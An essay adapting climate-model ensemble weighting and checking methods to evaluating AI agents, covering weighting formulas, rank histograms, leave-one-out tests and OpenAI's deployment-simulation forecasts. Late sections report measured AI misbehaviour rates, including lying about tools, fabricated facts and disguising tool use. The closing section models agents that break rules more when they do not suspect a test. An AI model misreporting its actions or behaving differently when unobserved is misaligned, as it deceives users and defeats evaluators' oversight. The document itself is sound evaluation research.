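Their formula gives less weight to models that fit the observations badly and to models that resemble others in the ensemble. The weight of model $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

where $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$ and the observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. Both are root-mean-square differences, meaning that researchers square the differences, average them and take the square root.

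The numerator measures realism. It is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 at distance $\sigma_D$ from them, and 0.02 at twice that distance. The denominator is roughly the number of copies of the model in the ensemble. It starts at 1, for the model itself, and every other model adds between 0 (completely different) and 1 (identical). Two identical models therefore each get half the weight that one would get alone. Researchers then divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to one.

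Someone has to choose the two constants. A very large $\sigma_D$ makes the weights almost equal, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on a few models. Knutti and colleagues chose $\sigma_D$ with a pseudo-reality test, in which they treated each model in turn as the real climate and predicted it from the others. They took the smallest value at which the predicted 90% range contained the right answer about 90% of the time, which was 0.37. When they allowed only one model per institution, $\sigma_D$ rose to 0.57 and the projected ranges became about 20% wider. A poor model, at a distance of 0.74, gets 2% of a perfect model's weight when $\sigma_D$ is 0.37 and 19% when it is 0.57.

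The other constant, $\sigma_S$, sets how close two models must be to count as similar. Knutti and colleagues used 0.5 and found that the results depended little on the exact value. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of weighting schemes suitable for incorporating large ensembles*, scaled their distances differently and chose about 0.25. They wanted a value large enough for repeated runs of one model to count as copies, but not so large that most of the ensemble did too.

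Knutti and colleagues tried the formula on Arctic sea ice in September. Equal weighting is hard to defend in this case, because some models simulate almost no September ice today, while others simulate more in 2100 than the Arctic has now. They measured each model's realism on four quantities: the average September ice extent from 1980 to 2013, its trend, the average temperature in each month, and how much monthly temperatures vary from year to year. Under moderate emissions, the unweighted range for 2100 is too wide to be conclusive. The weighted range runs from zero to about 4 million square kilometres, with the Arctic close to ice-free in September.

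Weighting by any one of the four quantities gave either a similar decline to equal weighting or a faster one. But Knutti and colleagues warn against using the trend alone, because the recent rapid loss of ice may be partly due to chance. If so, models that match it exactly would get too much weight.

The denominator matters most when one model contributes many runs. Merrifield and colleagues added 200 runs from three models to an archive of 88 runs, so weighting every run equally would have given those three models 69% of the total weight. Dividing each model's weight by its number of runs cut their share to less than 10%. Basing the denominator on distances between runs worked less well at first, because two runs of one model, which differ only by chance, can have regional climates as different as those of two separate models. Distances based on large-scale maps of average temperature and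 air pressure were better at identifying runs of the same model. An evaluator who knows which offices came from the same template should use that knowledge directly, since distances may not reveal it.

### Three test offices

For agents, $D_i$ becomes the distance between test office $i$ and the deployment records, and $S_{ij}$ the distance between test offices $i$ and $j$. Evaluators could measure both on features such as the number of obsolete drafts, the share of requests that don't name a file, and how often logins expire. These features have different units, so evaluators would first divide each difference by its typical size, as Knutti and colleagues do. They should choose features that affect the pass rate, not ones that only make an office look authentic, such as its letterheads. Designed experiments can identify which features affect the pass rate.

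Suppose a suite has three offices. Two are identical, and the agent passes 80% of the tasks in each. The third is completely different, and the agent passes 50% there. Equal weighting gives

$$\frac{80\%+80\%+50\%}{3}=70\%$$

If all three match the records equally well, the numerators cancel. The identical offices each have a denominator of 2 and the third has a denominator of 1, so the weights are in the proportions ½, ½ and 1. After rescaling, the average is

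$$0.25\times80\%+0.25\times80\%+0.5\times50\%=65\%$$

which is what the evaluators would get if they deleted the copy.

Knutti and colleagues say their formula meets the requirement that copies not change the result, but this holds exactly only when the other members are very different from the copied one. If the third office is at a distance of $\sigma_S$ from the identical pair, the average is 67.8%, whereas without the copy it would still be 65%. A builder could therefore shift the result slightly by adding copies.

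The choice of $\sigma_D$ can shift it much more. Suppose the third office, still completely different, is also less realistic, at a distance of 1 from the records compared with 0.5 for the identical pair:

| $\sigma_D$ | Weight of the third office | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 66.4% |
| 1 | 32% | 70.4% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 78.6% |

A supplier that chose this constant after seeing the results could add 12 points to its agent's pass rate.

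Evaluators also need to adapt the formula because there are many real offices but only one Earth. If 30% of customers' work is in email, a test office that reproduces email work perfectly may still be far from the average of the records. The formula would then penalise it like a climate model with the wrong temperature. Evaluators should instead compare each test office with real offices of the same kind. The formula then sets the weights within each kind $h$, and the deployment distribution sets the weights between kinds:

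$$\hat T(a)=\sum_h P_h\,\frac{\sum_{i\in h}w_i\,m(a,i)}{\sum_{i\in h}w_i}$$

Here $P_h$ is the share of real work of kind $h$. Evaluators who know only a range for $P_h$ can report a range for the result. In the example with equally realistic offices, 65% is right only if each kind of office accounts for half of the real work. If two-thirds of the real work is in offices like the identical pair, the right figure is 70%, however many copies the suite contains.

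### The dispute over "hot" models

Weighting became an urgent question for climate scientists because so many models in CMIP's sixth phase have a high climate sensitivity. The sensitivity is above 5°C in 18% of them, and 27% are more sensitive than any model in the previous phase. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

The IPCC moved away from equal weighting for its projections of global temperature. It combined a simple model tuned to the assessed climate sensitivity with three studies that had adjusted the models to past warming. This produced only global averages, so many researchers who needed regional or daily results kept averaging all the models. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* cites a marine extinction study that used averages of all the models. The study projected about 5°C of warming this century and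 18°C by 2300 under high emissions, with a mass extinction in the oceans.

*Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, called on researchers to recognise the problem. The proposed remedy, which Carbon Brief described more fully, is to keep only the models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This response is how much a model has warmed by the time slowly rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The screen discards 40% of the models, and the average of the rest closely matches the IPCC's projections. Screening on sensitivity itself, with limits of 2.5 and 4°C, gives similar results but discards 60%.

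A screen like this also discards useful information. The Government of British Columbia, which selected eight models for regional work, concedes that CanESM5 and UKESM1 are advanced models that simulate many processes well. Future drought risk in the North American southwest is highly uncertain but depends little on a model's sensitivity, so screening on sensitivity discards information about drought for little benefit.

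Carbon Brief's account also describes a way to keep every climate model by sorting results by amount of warming instead of by date. Researchers then look at rainfall when each model reaches 2°C, whenever that happens. Similarly, if agent evaluators' test offices are messier than real ones, they can keep the messiest offices and report the pass rate at each level of clutter.

The blog post *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts the screen as a stopgap but warns that modellers will tune their models to pass it. A model with a poor cloud formula can pass if the formula's errors cancel other errors in the model, but they may no longer cancel in a hotter climate. The post suggests requiring minimum standards on several measures, which would give modellers less reason to tune to any one of them. Benchmark builders would also be tempted to tune if office environments got more weight for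 matching the recorded number of obsolete drafts. They could match the number exactly and still make the drafts far too easy to tell apart from the current file.

A milder option is to keep the hot models but give them less weight, as *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* proposes. The IPCC's very likely range leaves roughly a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C. Counting each hot model as about a quarter of a model would cut their share of the total weight from 18% to 5%. The models would remain available for "what if" studies of severe warming, a use that *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) defends.

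Since the screening proposal, new evidence has counted mainly against models with low sensitivity. Satellites measure the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) compared the models with the separate trends in absorbed sunlight and radiated heat from 2001 to 2023. Every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range. The trend in the total imbalance has no clear relationship with sensitivity, so it could not have shown this.

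*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) instead used the average size of the imbalance from 2001 to 2025. Of 30 models, 13 agreed with the satellites, 15 were too low and two were too high. Models with sensitivities of 3 to 5°C fitted best. If that is right, a screen with limits of 2.5 and 4°C wrongly keeps some models below 3°C and wrongly drops some above 4°C.

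The two studies rely on the same satellite record, so they are not independent evidence. Most models also underestimate how fast the imbalance is growing, and Bimpiri and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is chance or model error. Lewis (2025) still defends a substantially lower estimate of climate sensitivity in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*. Anyone who screens models should therefore expect to revise the limits, and so should evaluators who weight test offices by usage records.

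Bimpiri and colleagues also found a reason to keep some of the outliers. Every run of CanESM5 has a larger energy imbalance and more warming than satellites and thermometers have measured, but the relationship between imbalance and later warming across its runs is consistent with the observations. A test office that is too easy for every agent may be worth keeping for the same reason.

### When weights do harm

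Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010), in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, argued that researchers may lose more from wrong weights than they can gain from the best ones. A simple case with two test offices shows why. Suppose their errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for the first office and 2 for the second:

| Weights (first office, second office) | Variance of the average's error |
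|---|---|
| Equal: 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Best: 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Reversed: 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.00 |

The loss from reversing the weights is three times the gain from getting them right. An evaluator would therefore have to identify the more accurate office more than three times out of four to benefit on average.

Weighting offices by their past accuracy takes a lot of data. If two offices are equally accurate and evaluators estimate each one's error variance from ten comparisons with real use, one estimate will be at least double the other about 29% of the time. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* gives an example with two systems for forecasting the next season's temperatures. The equally weighted average was more accurate than either system, and weights based on 40 years of past forecasts improved it further. But weights based on fewer than 20 years did worse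 than equal weights.

A climate model's past accuracy may also be a poor guide to its future accuracy. A formula that works in today's climate may fail in a warmer one, and processes that are minor now may become important. Weigel cites several studies that found only a weak relationship between how well models simulate the present and what they project. Merrifield and colleagues found practically no relationship across models between European winter warming in 1960–2009 and in 2050–2099, though they did find one for summer. Knutti and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that researchers may be using the same data to develop, evaluate and weight models, which would partly explain a good fit.

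Agent evaluators can check their predictions much sooner, but their weights will still go out of date as users give the agent different work.

Weighting by a single variable can also make a projection look more certain than it is. *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* (2024) examined rainfall projections from models weighted by past global temperature. Projections of global average rainfall improved but could be overconfident, and regional results were mixed. Models that get temperature right may agree about rainfall only because there are few of them or because they share code. An agent test has the same weakness if evaluators weight offices by clutter alone. If the offices with realistic clutter all came from one builder, similar pass rates across them would be weak evidence about real offices.

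Knutti and colleagues reply in their 2017 paper that weights based on an irrelevant measure of realism are effectively random, and that random weights barely change the average of a large ensemble. They worry just as much about giving full weight to poor models and repeated copies. Their reply is less reassuring for a suite with offices from only six builders, because random weights could change its average considerably.

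They also ask anyone who weights models to publish the unweighted results, explain why each measure of realism matters, and check whether other measures and datasets give similar results. If the results change a lot between them, the weighting is probably too strong. An agent supplier could follow all of this advice with little extra work. In the example with three offices, it would have to publish the unweighted 70% next to the weighted 78.6%, and readers could see that the higher figure depends on the choice of $\sigma_D$.

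### Frequency, consequence and realism

Evaluators can weight an environment by how often it occurs, by how much damage failures do there, or by how closely it resembles real conditions. The resulting averages mean different things. Suppose an accountancy firm has an agent that does three kinds of work:

| | Drafting notes | Updating client records | Sending payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 70% | 25% | 5% |
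| Pass rate in tests | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Cost of a failure | $10 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Realism of the tests (0 to 1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Weighting by frequency gives 73.5%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen request succeeds, if the tests are accurate.

To weight by consequence, evaluators multiply each share of requests by the cost of a failure. Payments then get 72% of the weight, and the average falls to 54.8%. This is the share of the money at stake that the agent handles correctly. The firm may find the expected loss easier to use:

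$$0.7\times0.2\times\$10+0.25\times0.4\times\$50+0.05\times0.5\times\$1{,}000=\$31.40\text{ per request}$$

If evaluators weighted by cost and ignored the shares of requests, they would get 50.8%. That figure doesn't describe anyone's use of the agent, because it would be the same whether payments made up 5% of requests or 0.1%. The severity-weighted scores in the HAAF experiment have the same limitation.

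Weighting environments by realism gives 70.6%. This average weights each kind of work by how well evaluators can simulate it, and no firm has that mix of work. It also reduces payments to 6% of the weight because a convincing simulated bank is hard to build. Realism weights can therefore give too little weight to the most dangerous work if that work is also the hardest to simulate.

It is better to keep payments at full weight and widen the uncertainty. If the unrealistic tests could be off by 20 points either way, the frequency-weighted pass rate would range only from 72.5% to 74.5%, but the expected loss would range from $21.40 to $41.40 per request. The firm can then see that it should pay for a better simulation of payments before spending more on testing notes. Realism weights are more useful for combining several tests of the same work, for example when one simulated bank is much closer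 to the real one than another.

### Rankings under random weights

When nobody can defend a particular set of weights, evaluators can check how far a ranking depends on them. Sha and Zhao did this for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which test language models on questions and not agents on tasks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the model that leads under equal weights lost first place:

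| Random weights | Leader changes |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately close to equal | 19% |
| Every combination equally likely | 38% |
| Most of the weight usually on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

With every combination equally likely, 23 different models reached first place. The leader under equal weights came only 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

Near-duplicate benchmarks also affect the ranking. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, so the average counts nearly the same result twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth place, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. The leaderboard therefore seems much more reliable for choosing a shortlist than for identifying the best model.

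They also prove a limit on what weights can achieve. If two benchmarks' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, no average with positive weights can have a correlation with both of them above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

For the mathematics and story-reasoning benchmarks, the limit is 0.87 across all models but only 0.42 among the 188 well-known ones, whose two scores are negatively correlated. A buyer choosing among those 188 should look at the two scores separately.

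Weights on individual questions can matter too. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tried 100,000 random weightings of the questions within each benchmark. The top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, but in less than 0.01% of them on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles to summarise.

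These percentages measure how sensitive a ranking is to the weights. They are not the probability that the ranking is wrong for a particular buyer, because most random weights don't resemble anyone's work. A change in which model ranks first may also matter little if the top models are nearly tied.

Usage records can make a big difference to the comparison between the office agent and its rival from earlier. The office agent is better in tidy and cluttered folders, and the rival is better with email. If every mix of these three environments is equally likely, including offices that keep everything in email, the office agent does better overall in only 50% of mixes. If the mix has to stay within the limits from customers' records, with email between 5% and 30% of requests, the office agent does better in 93%.

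## Checking test results against deployment

Customers' records can show how often the office agent will meet each kind of office, but its pass rate in each kind still comes from simulations. Evaluators can check those rates once customers are using the agent. Until then, they have only the test offices and must work out what the spread of results across them implies about the next real office. Climate scientists face the same question when they ask whether they can treat the spread across their models as a probability. The answer depends on which is right of the two interpretations described by Knutti and colleagues.

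### Two readings of an ensemble

On the first reading, the members of an ensemble scatter around the truth $T$. Member $i$ gives

$$x_i=T+e_i$$

where the errors $e_i$ are independent, average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the mean of $M$ members is the average of their errors, so its variance is $\sigma^2/M$, which shrinks to zero as members are added. Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion (2021), in *From Many to One*, call the quantity that the average estimates the models' "consensus", which need not be the truth.

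On the second reading, the members and the truth all come from one population with mean $\mu$:

$$x_i=\mu+e_i,\qquad T=\mu+e_0$$

The error of the mean is now the average of the $e_i$ minus $e_0$, and its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}+\sigma^2$$

More members reduce the first term but never the second. If pass rates vary between offices with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error of the average is:

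| Test offices | Offices scatter around the truth | Truth is one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 14.1 points |
| 4 | 5 points | 11.2 points |
| 16 | 2.5 points | 10.3 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 10.0 points |

Scientists can treat the ensemble's spread as a probability only under the second reading, in which the truth is one more draw. Under that reading, if a tenth of a large ensemble lies above some value, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the truth does too.

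Both readings can be right at once for agents, whereas climate scientists have to choose between them because there is only one Earth. If the test offices are a fair sample of accountancy firms, their average pass rate estimates the average over all such firms, with the errors in the middle column. The pass rate at one particular firm is another draw from the same distribution, with the errors in the last column. A supplier with 100 test offices could therefore know its overall pass rate to within a percentage point or so and still be about ten points out for a typical customer.

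Neither reading allows for an error $b$ that every member shares. If $b$ has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the mean's error is $\tau^2+\sigma^2/M$. This is the second reading's formula with $\tau^2$ replacing the $\sigma^2$ term that doesn't shrink as $M$ grows. Under the second reading, that term equals the variance among members, so we can estimate it from their spread. We can't estimate $\tau^2$ this way, because a shared error can be any size and adds nothing to the spread.

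Past temperatures provide some evidence about which description fits climate models. *Climate projections* (Reifen and Toumi, 2009) compared 17 models with 20th-century observations and averaged the models in every possible combination. The error fell steeply over the first few models and then levelled off. With $M$ models, the error would fall in proportion to $1/M^{0.5}$ if all errors were independent, but if a shared error dominates, it sets a floor and the error above that floor falls roughly in proportion to $1/M$. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.6 for ten-year global averages to nearly 1 for Siberia. With only 17 models these exponents are rough, but they suggest that shared errors matter much more for regions than for the globe.

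### Rank histograms

Scientists use a *rank histogram* to test the second reading against observations. For each place, they count how many of the $M$ models give a lower value than the observed one, which produces a rank from 0 to $M$. If the observation is another draw from the same distribution as the models, all $M+1$ ranks are equally likely, and the histogram over many places is flat. A U shape suggests that the ensemble is too narrow, because observations often fall outside it. A dome suggests that it is too wide, and a slope suggests that it is biased.

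The two readings predict very different histograms. If 24 models scatter independently around the truth, between 7 and 17 of them would lie below it about 98% of the time. With a flat histogram, that would happen only 44% of the time. In 2010, Annan and Hargreaves drew such histograms for CMIP's third phase and found them fairly flat, with a slight dome and some modest biases. This was decent evidence for the second reading and strong evidence against the first, at least for the present climate.

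A flat histogram is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring places have similar errors, so a thousand places may amount to only a few dozen independent checks. Errors can also cancel. An ensemble that is too warm in some regions and too cold in others tends to produce a U-shaped histogram, but if its spread is also too wide, the histogram may be flat.

Evaluators can draw the same histogram once they have results from customers. Suppose they have nine test offices and 30 customers, and count for each customer how many test offices had a lower pass rate. If the test offices were random draws from the same population as the customers, about three customers should fall at each of the ten ranks, from zero to nine. If 12 of the 30 customers instead have lower pass rates than every test office, the tests are almost certainly too easy, because nine random draws would all land above the bottom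 40% of the population only about 1% of the time ($0.6^9$).

### Treating one model as the truth

Nobody can draw a rank histogram for the climate of 2100. Instead, scientists use *pseudo-reality tests*, also called perfect-model tests, like the one with which Knutti and colleagues set the strength of their weights:

1. Choose a model and treat its simulation of the past and future as what really happens.
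2. Hide its future, and use its past as the observations.
3. Apply the complete forecasting method to the other models, including any weights, to get a range for 2100.
4. Check whether the range contains the chosen model's value for 2100.
5. Repeat with every other model as the truth, and count how often the range was right.

A 90% range should contain the true value about 90% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, the method is overconfident even when the truth behaves like a climate model. In step 3, scientists should leave out models closely related to the chosen one, because including another model from the same centre makes the prediction too easy.

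The alternative is to hold back part of the real record. Reifen and Toumi picked the models that best matched the observations in one 20-year period and tested them on the next. The selected models predicted global temperature no better than all 17 together. In Siberia, small selected groups did slightly better on average but beat the full set in only 62% of the periods. Of the eight best models in one period, 62% dropped out of the top eight in the next. Random selection would give 53%, so a model's success in one period was essentially no guide to its success in the next.

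The most disputed use of other models as stand-ins for reality is UKCP09, a set of climate projections that the British government published in 2009. It gave probabilities for temperature and rainfall in 25-kilometre squares up to the end of the century. The Met Office produced the projections by running one climate model with many parameter settings and giving more weight to the versions that fitted observations better. To allow for errors in the model's structure, which no parameter setting could fix, it estimated their size by measuring how much its model differed from a dozen models built elsewhere.

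Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth objected in 2013 that this step measures how much the models differ from one another, when a planner needs to know how much they differ from the Earth's climate. All the models had coarse grids and simplified many of the same processes, so the Earth's climate could easily fall outside their range. Frigg and several colleagues also used a simple chaotic equation to show that a model with a tiny structural error can produce badly misleading probabilities after a few steps. They concluded that UKCP09's detailed local probabilities were not a sound basis for decisions.

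The Met Office's scientists had acknowledged that their method could not include errors common to all models, and had presented the probabilities as conditional on the evidence and the method. In a 2016 philosophical reply, Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin pointed out that the critics' general case is an argument by analogy, and that a toy equation may differ from climate models in ways that matter. For instance, a long-term average that responds to rising greenhouse gases may be much less sensitive to small errors than the path of a chaotic system.

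The reply works fairly well for broad trends such as warming over the whole country, but less well for summer rainfall in a single 25-kilometre square. Calling the probabilities conditional on the models sharing no errors is accurate, but it doesn't help an engineer sizing a drain, who needs the actual chance of heavy rain. The same objection would apply to a supplier that estimated its simulated office's error by comparing it with other simulated offices.

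### Leaving out one office at a time

The agent version of a pseudo-reality test predicts the result in each test office from the others. Suppose ten builders have each made one office, and the agent passes 75, 72, 70, 69, 68, 66, 63, 61, 58 and 41% of the tasks in them. The evaluator sets one office aside, calculates the mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the other nine, and predicts

$$\bar m\pm 1.40\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{9}}$$

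With nine offices, the factor 1.40 gives an 80% range if pass rates roughly follow a normal curve. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new office's own peculiarities, and the 1/9 accounts for uncertainty about the mean, as in the second reading.

| Result in the office left out | Mean of the other nine | 80% range | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63.1% | 49–77% | Yes |
| 58% | 65.0% | 50–80% | Yes |
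| 41% | 66.9% | 59–75% | No |

The other seven offices are also hits, so the hit rate is nine in ten. That is consistent with an 80% range, but ten offices are too few to confirm it, because ranges that were right only 70% of the time would still get nine or ten hits about 15% of the time. The miss, the office with 41%, is more useful than the hit rate. If it is the only office that keeps its files in email, the evaluator should make email a separate class and test more such offices. The range for an eleventh office, based on all ten, is about 50% to 78%.

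If one builder made several offices, the evaluator should leave them all out together. Otherwise the test measures how well that builder's offices predict each other, and the ranges will be too narrow for offices built by anyone else.

Like the test for duplicate offices, this one can't detect an error that all the built offices share. Suppose none of the ten builders included expired logins, and in real offices these lower the pass rate by ten points. The hit rate would still be nine in ten, but the range of 50% to 78% would contain only about 65% of real offices. Pseudo-reality tests of climate models have the same weakness. To find such an error, evaluators have to compare the built offices with something outside the ensemble.

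### From one benchmark to the next

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents by *predictive validity* instead of average score. Predictive validity is defined as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tests and their ranks on something else. The paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Its broadest evidence comes from Bandel and colleagues, who found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the agent that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other in about 61% of pairs of agents when the correlation is 0.32 and about 83% when it is 0.85, compared with 50% by chance.

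Their other main evidence is a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes two tracks, one for improving how the agent plans and one for improving how it carries out a fixed plan. Every team used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment.

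| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The 11.3-point drop in planning could have several causes, and we can't tell how much each contributed. The hidden scenarios may have been harder. The organisers also used each team's best public result from up to 50 attempts, which is partly luck. Each scenario is worth nine points, so the drop is a little over one scenario per team.

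In execution, the average score hardly changed between the public and hidden tests, but the teams' ranking changed a lot. Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores give no information about hidden performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the 13 teams had only five different public scores and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* more sensibly treats the result as only suggestive.

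A change in conditions can also leave the ranking of agents intact while making their test scores poor forecasts of performance in deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a benchmark of equipment faults on which the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors, even though the task format was the same. Another result fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when precise requests were replaced with the vaguer ones that operators write. If every agent lost 40 points, the ranks would be unchanged and predictive validity would be perfect, but a factory that expected a pass rate of 84% would get fewer than half of its motor faults diagnosed.

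The paper proposes a test similar to leaving out one office. Evaluators would rank agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets, such as chillers and hydraulic pumps, and check whether the ranking holds on the sixth. Nobody has run this test yet. Even a good result would only show that one part of the benchmark predicts another. The researchers acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override the agent.

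Other evidence is mixed. *PACE* (2026) cites several analyses in which scores on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks predicted which models people prefer, but it notes that preference is quite different from success at agents' tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) predicted each of six models' success from benchmark scores and task features, using data on the other five. Two more detailed measures of the models' capabilities gave nearly the same accuracy, but six models are too few to rule out a useful difference.

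### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

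This removes the problem of choosing a mix of tasks, because the conversations are already a sample of real use. They come from before the release, so they can still miss changes in how people use the new model. The results for GPT-5.4 include some very good forecasts and some poor ones (all figures are cases per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
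|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. But the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, was too low by a factor of 21.

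The simulations predicted changes in disallowed content better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests seven. This is good evidence that a representative sample predicts change better than a collection of hard cases.

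A simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was harder to beat and did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p=0.66$ in a test of whether it was better). Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

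They also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with observed rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for the old model's rates.

The overall comparison is fragile in both directions, because the scoring rule gives common behaviours most of the influence. For a predicted rate $p$ and $K$ cases in $N$ replies, the penalty is

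$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

which is lowest, on average, for a forecaster who gives the true rate. Without the poor forecast for fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. The timing also deserves a caveat. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the scored versions come from a revision after the release, though before the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not clearly beat the old model's rates either.

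Williams and colleagues traced the errors by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which may be the most useful part of their work for agent evaluators. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference between the simulated replies and the real ones must come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The office-agent supplier could do the same by rebuilding a customer's office and giving the current agent the tasks it has already done there. If the agent passes 75% in the copy but passed 65% in the original, the copy is too easy, and the supplier can correct for this before testing the next agent.

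These scored forecasts cover single replies in a chat. A coding agent's work can depend on hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. A model that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had this access. Sessions that look real to a model can still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour, but when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its rates were close to the real ones.

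OpenAI has since used the method on newer agents. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI can check such predictions about an agent by counting the same warnings in real use.

Outside evaluators lack such records, but they can use public ones with less accuracy. Estimates based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That may be accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase in some behaviour. It is not yet known whether old public records would work as well for agents.

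### Scores within weeks

OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour between 7 and 21 days after its release, whereas climate scientists have to wait decades for outcomes to compare with their forecasts. Agent evaluators can use such quick results to improve their own forecasts, provided they write them down before seeing the outcomes.

Suppose a supplier gives an 80% range for the agent's pass rate at each of 50 customers. About 40 of the results should fall inside their ranges, with a standard deviation of about three if the customers are independent. In that case, a count of only 30 would be strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow. But the customers share one agent and one supplier, so their results may not be independent. If an update breaks logins everywhere in the same week, 20 results outside their ranges may have a single cause. The supplier should look at several releases before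 it decides how much to widen its ranges.

Deployment results can share errors with tests too. OpenAI used the same grader before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable. But if the grader misses half of all fabricated facts each time, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the measured one. The office-agent supplier has a similar problem if it counts a task as passed whenever the customer doesn't complain. Having people check random samples of test and deployment results would reveal this kind of error.

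### When agents recognise a test

Climate models cannot tell whether anyone is checking them, but AI agents sometimes can. Suppose an agent suspects a test with probability $r_{\text{test}}$ in tests and $r_{\text{use}}$ in real use, and breaks a rule with probability $h_{\text{suspects}}$ when it suspects a test and $h_{\text{not}}$ when it does not. If nothing else differs, the rate in real use exceeds the rate in tests by

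$$(r_{\text{test}}-r_{\text{use}})(h_{\text{not}}-h_{\text{suspects}})$$

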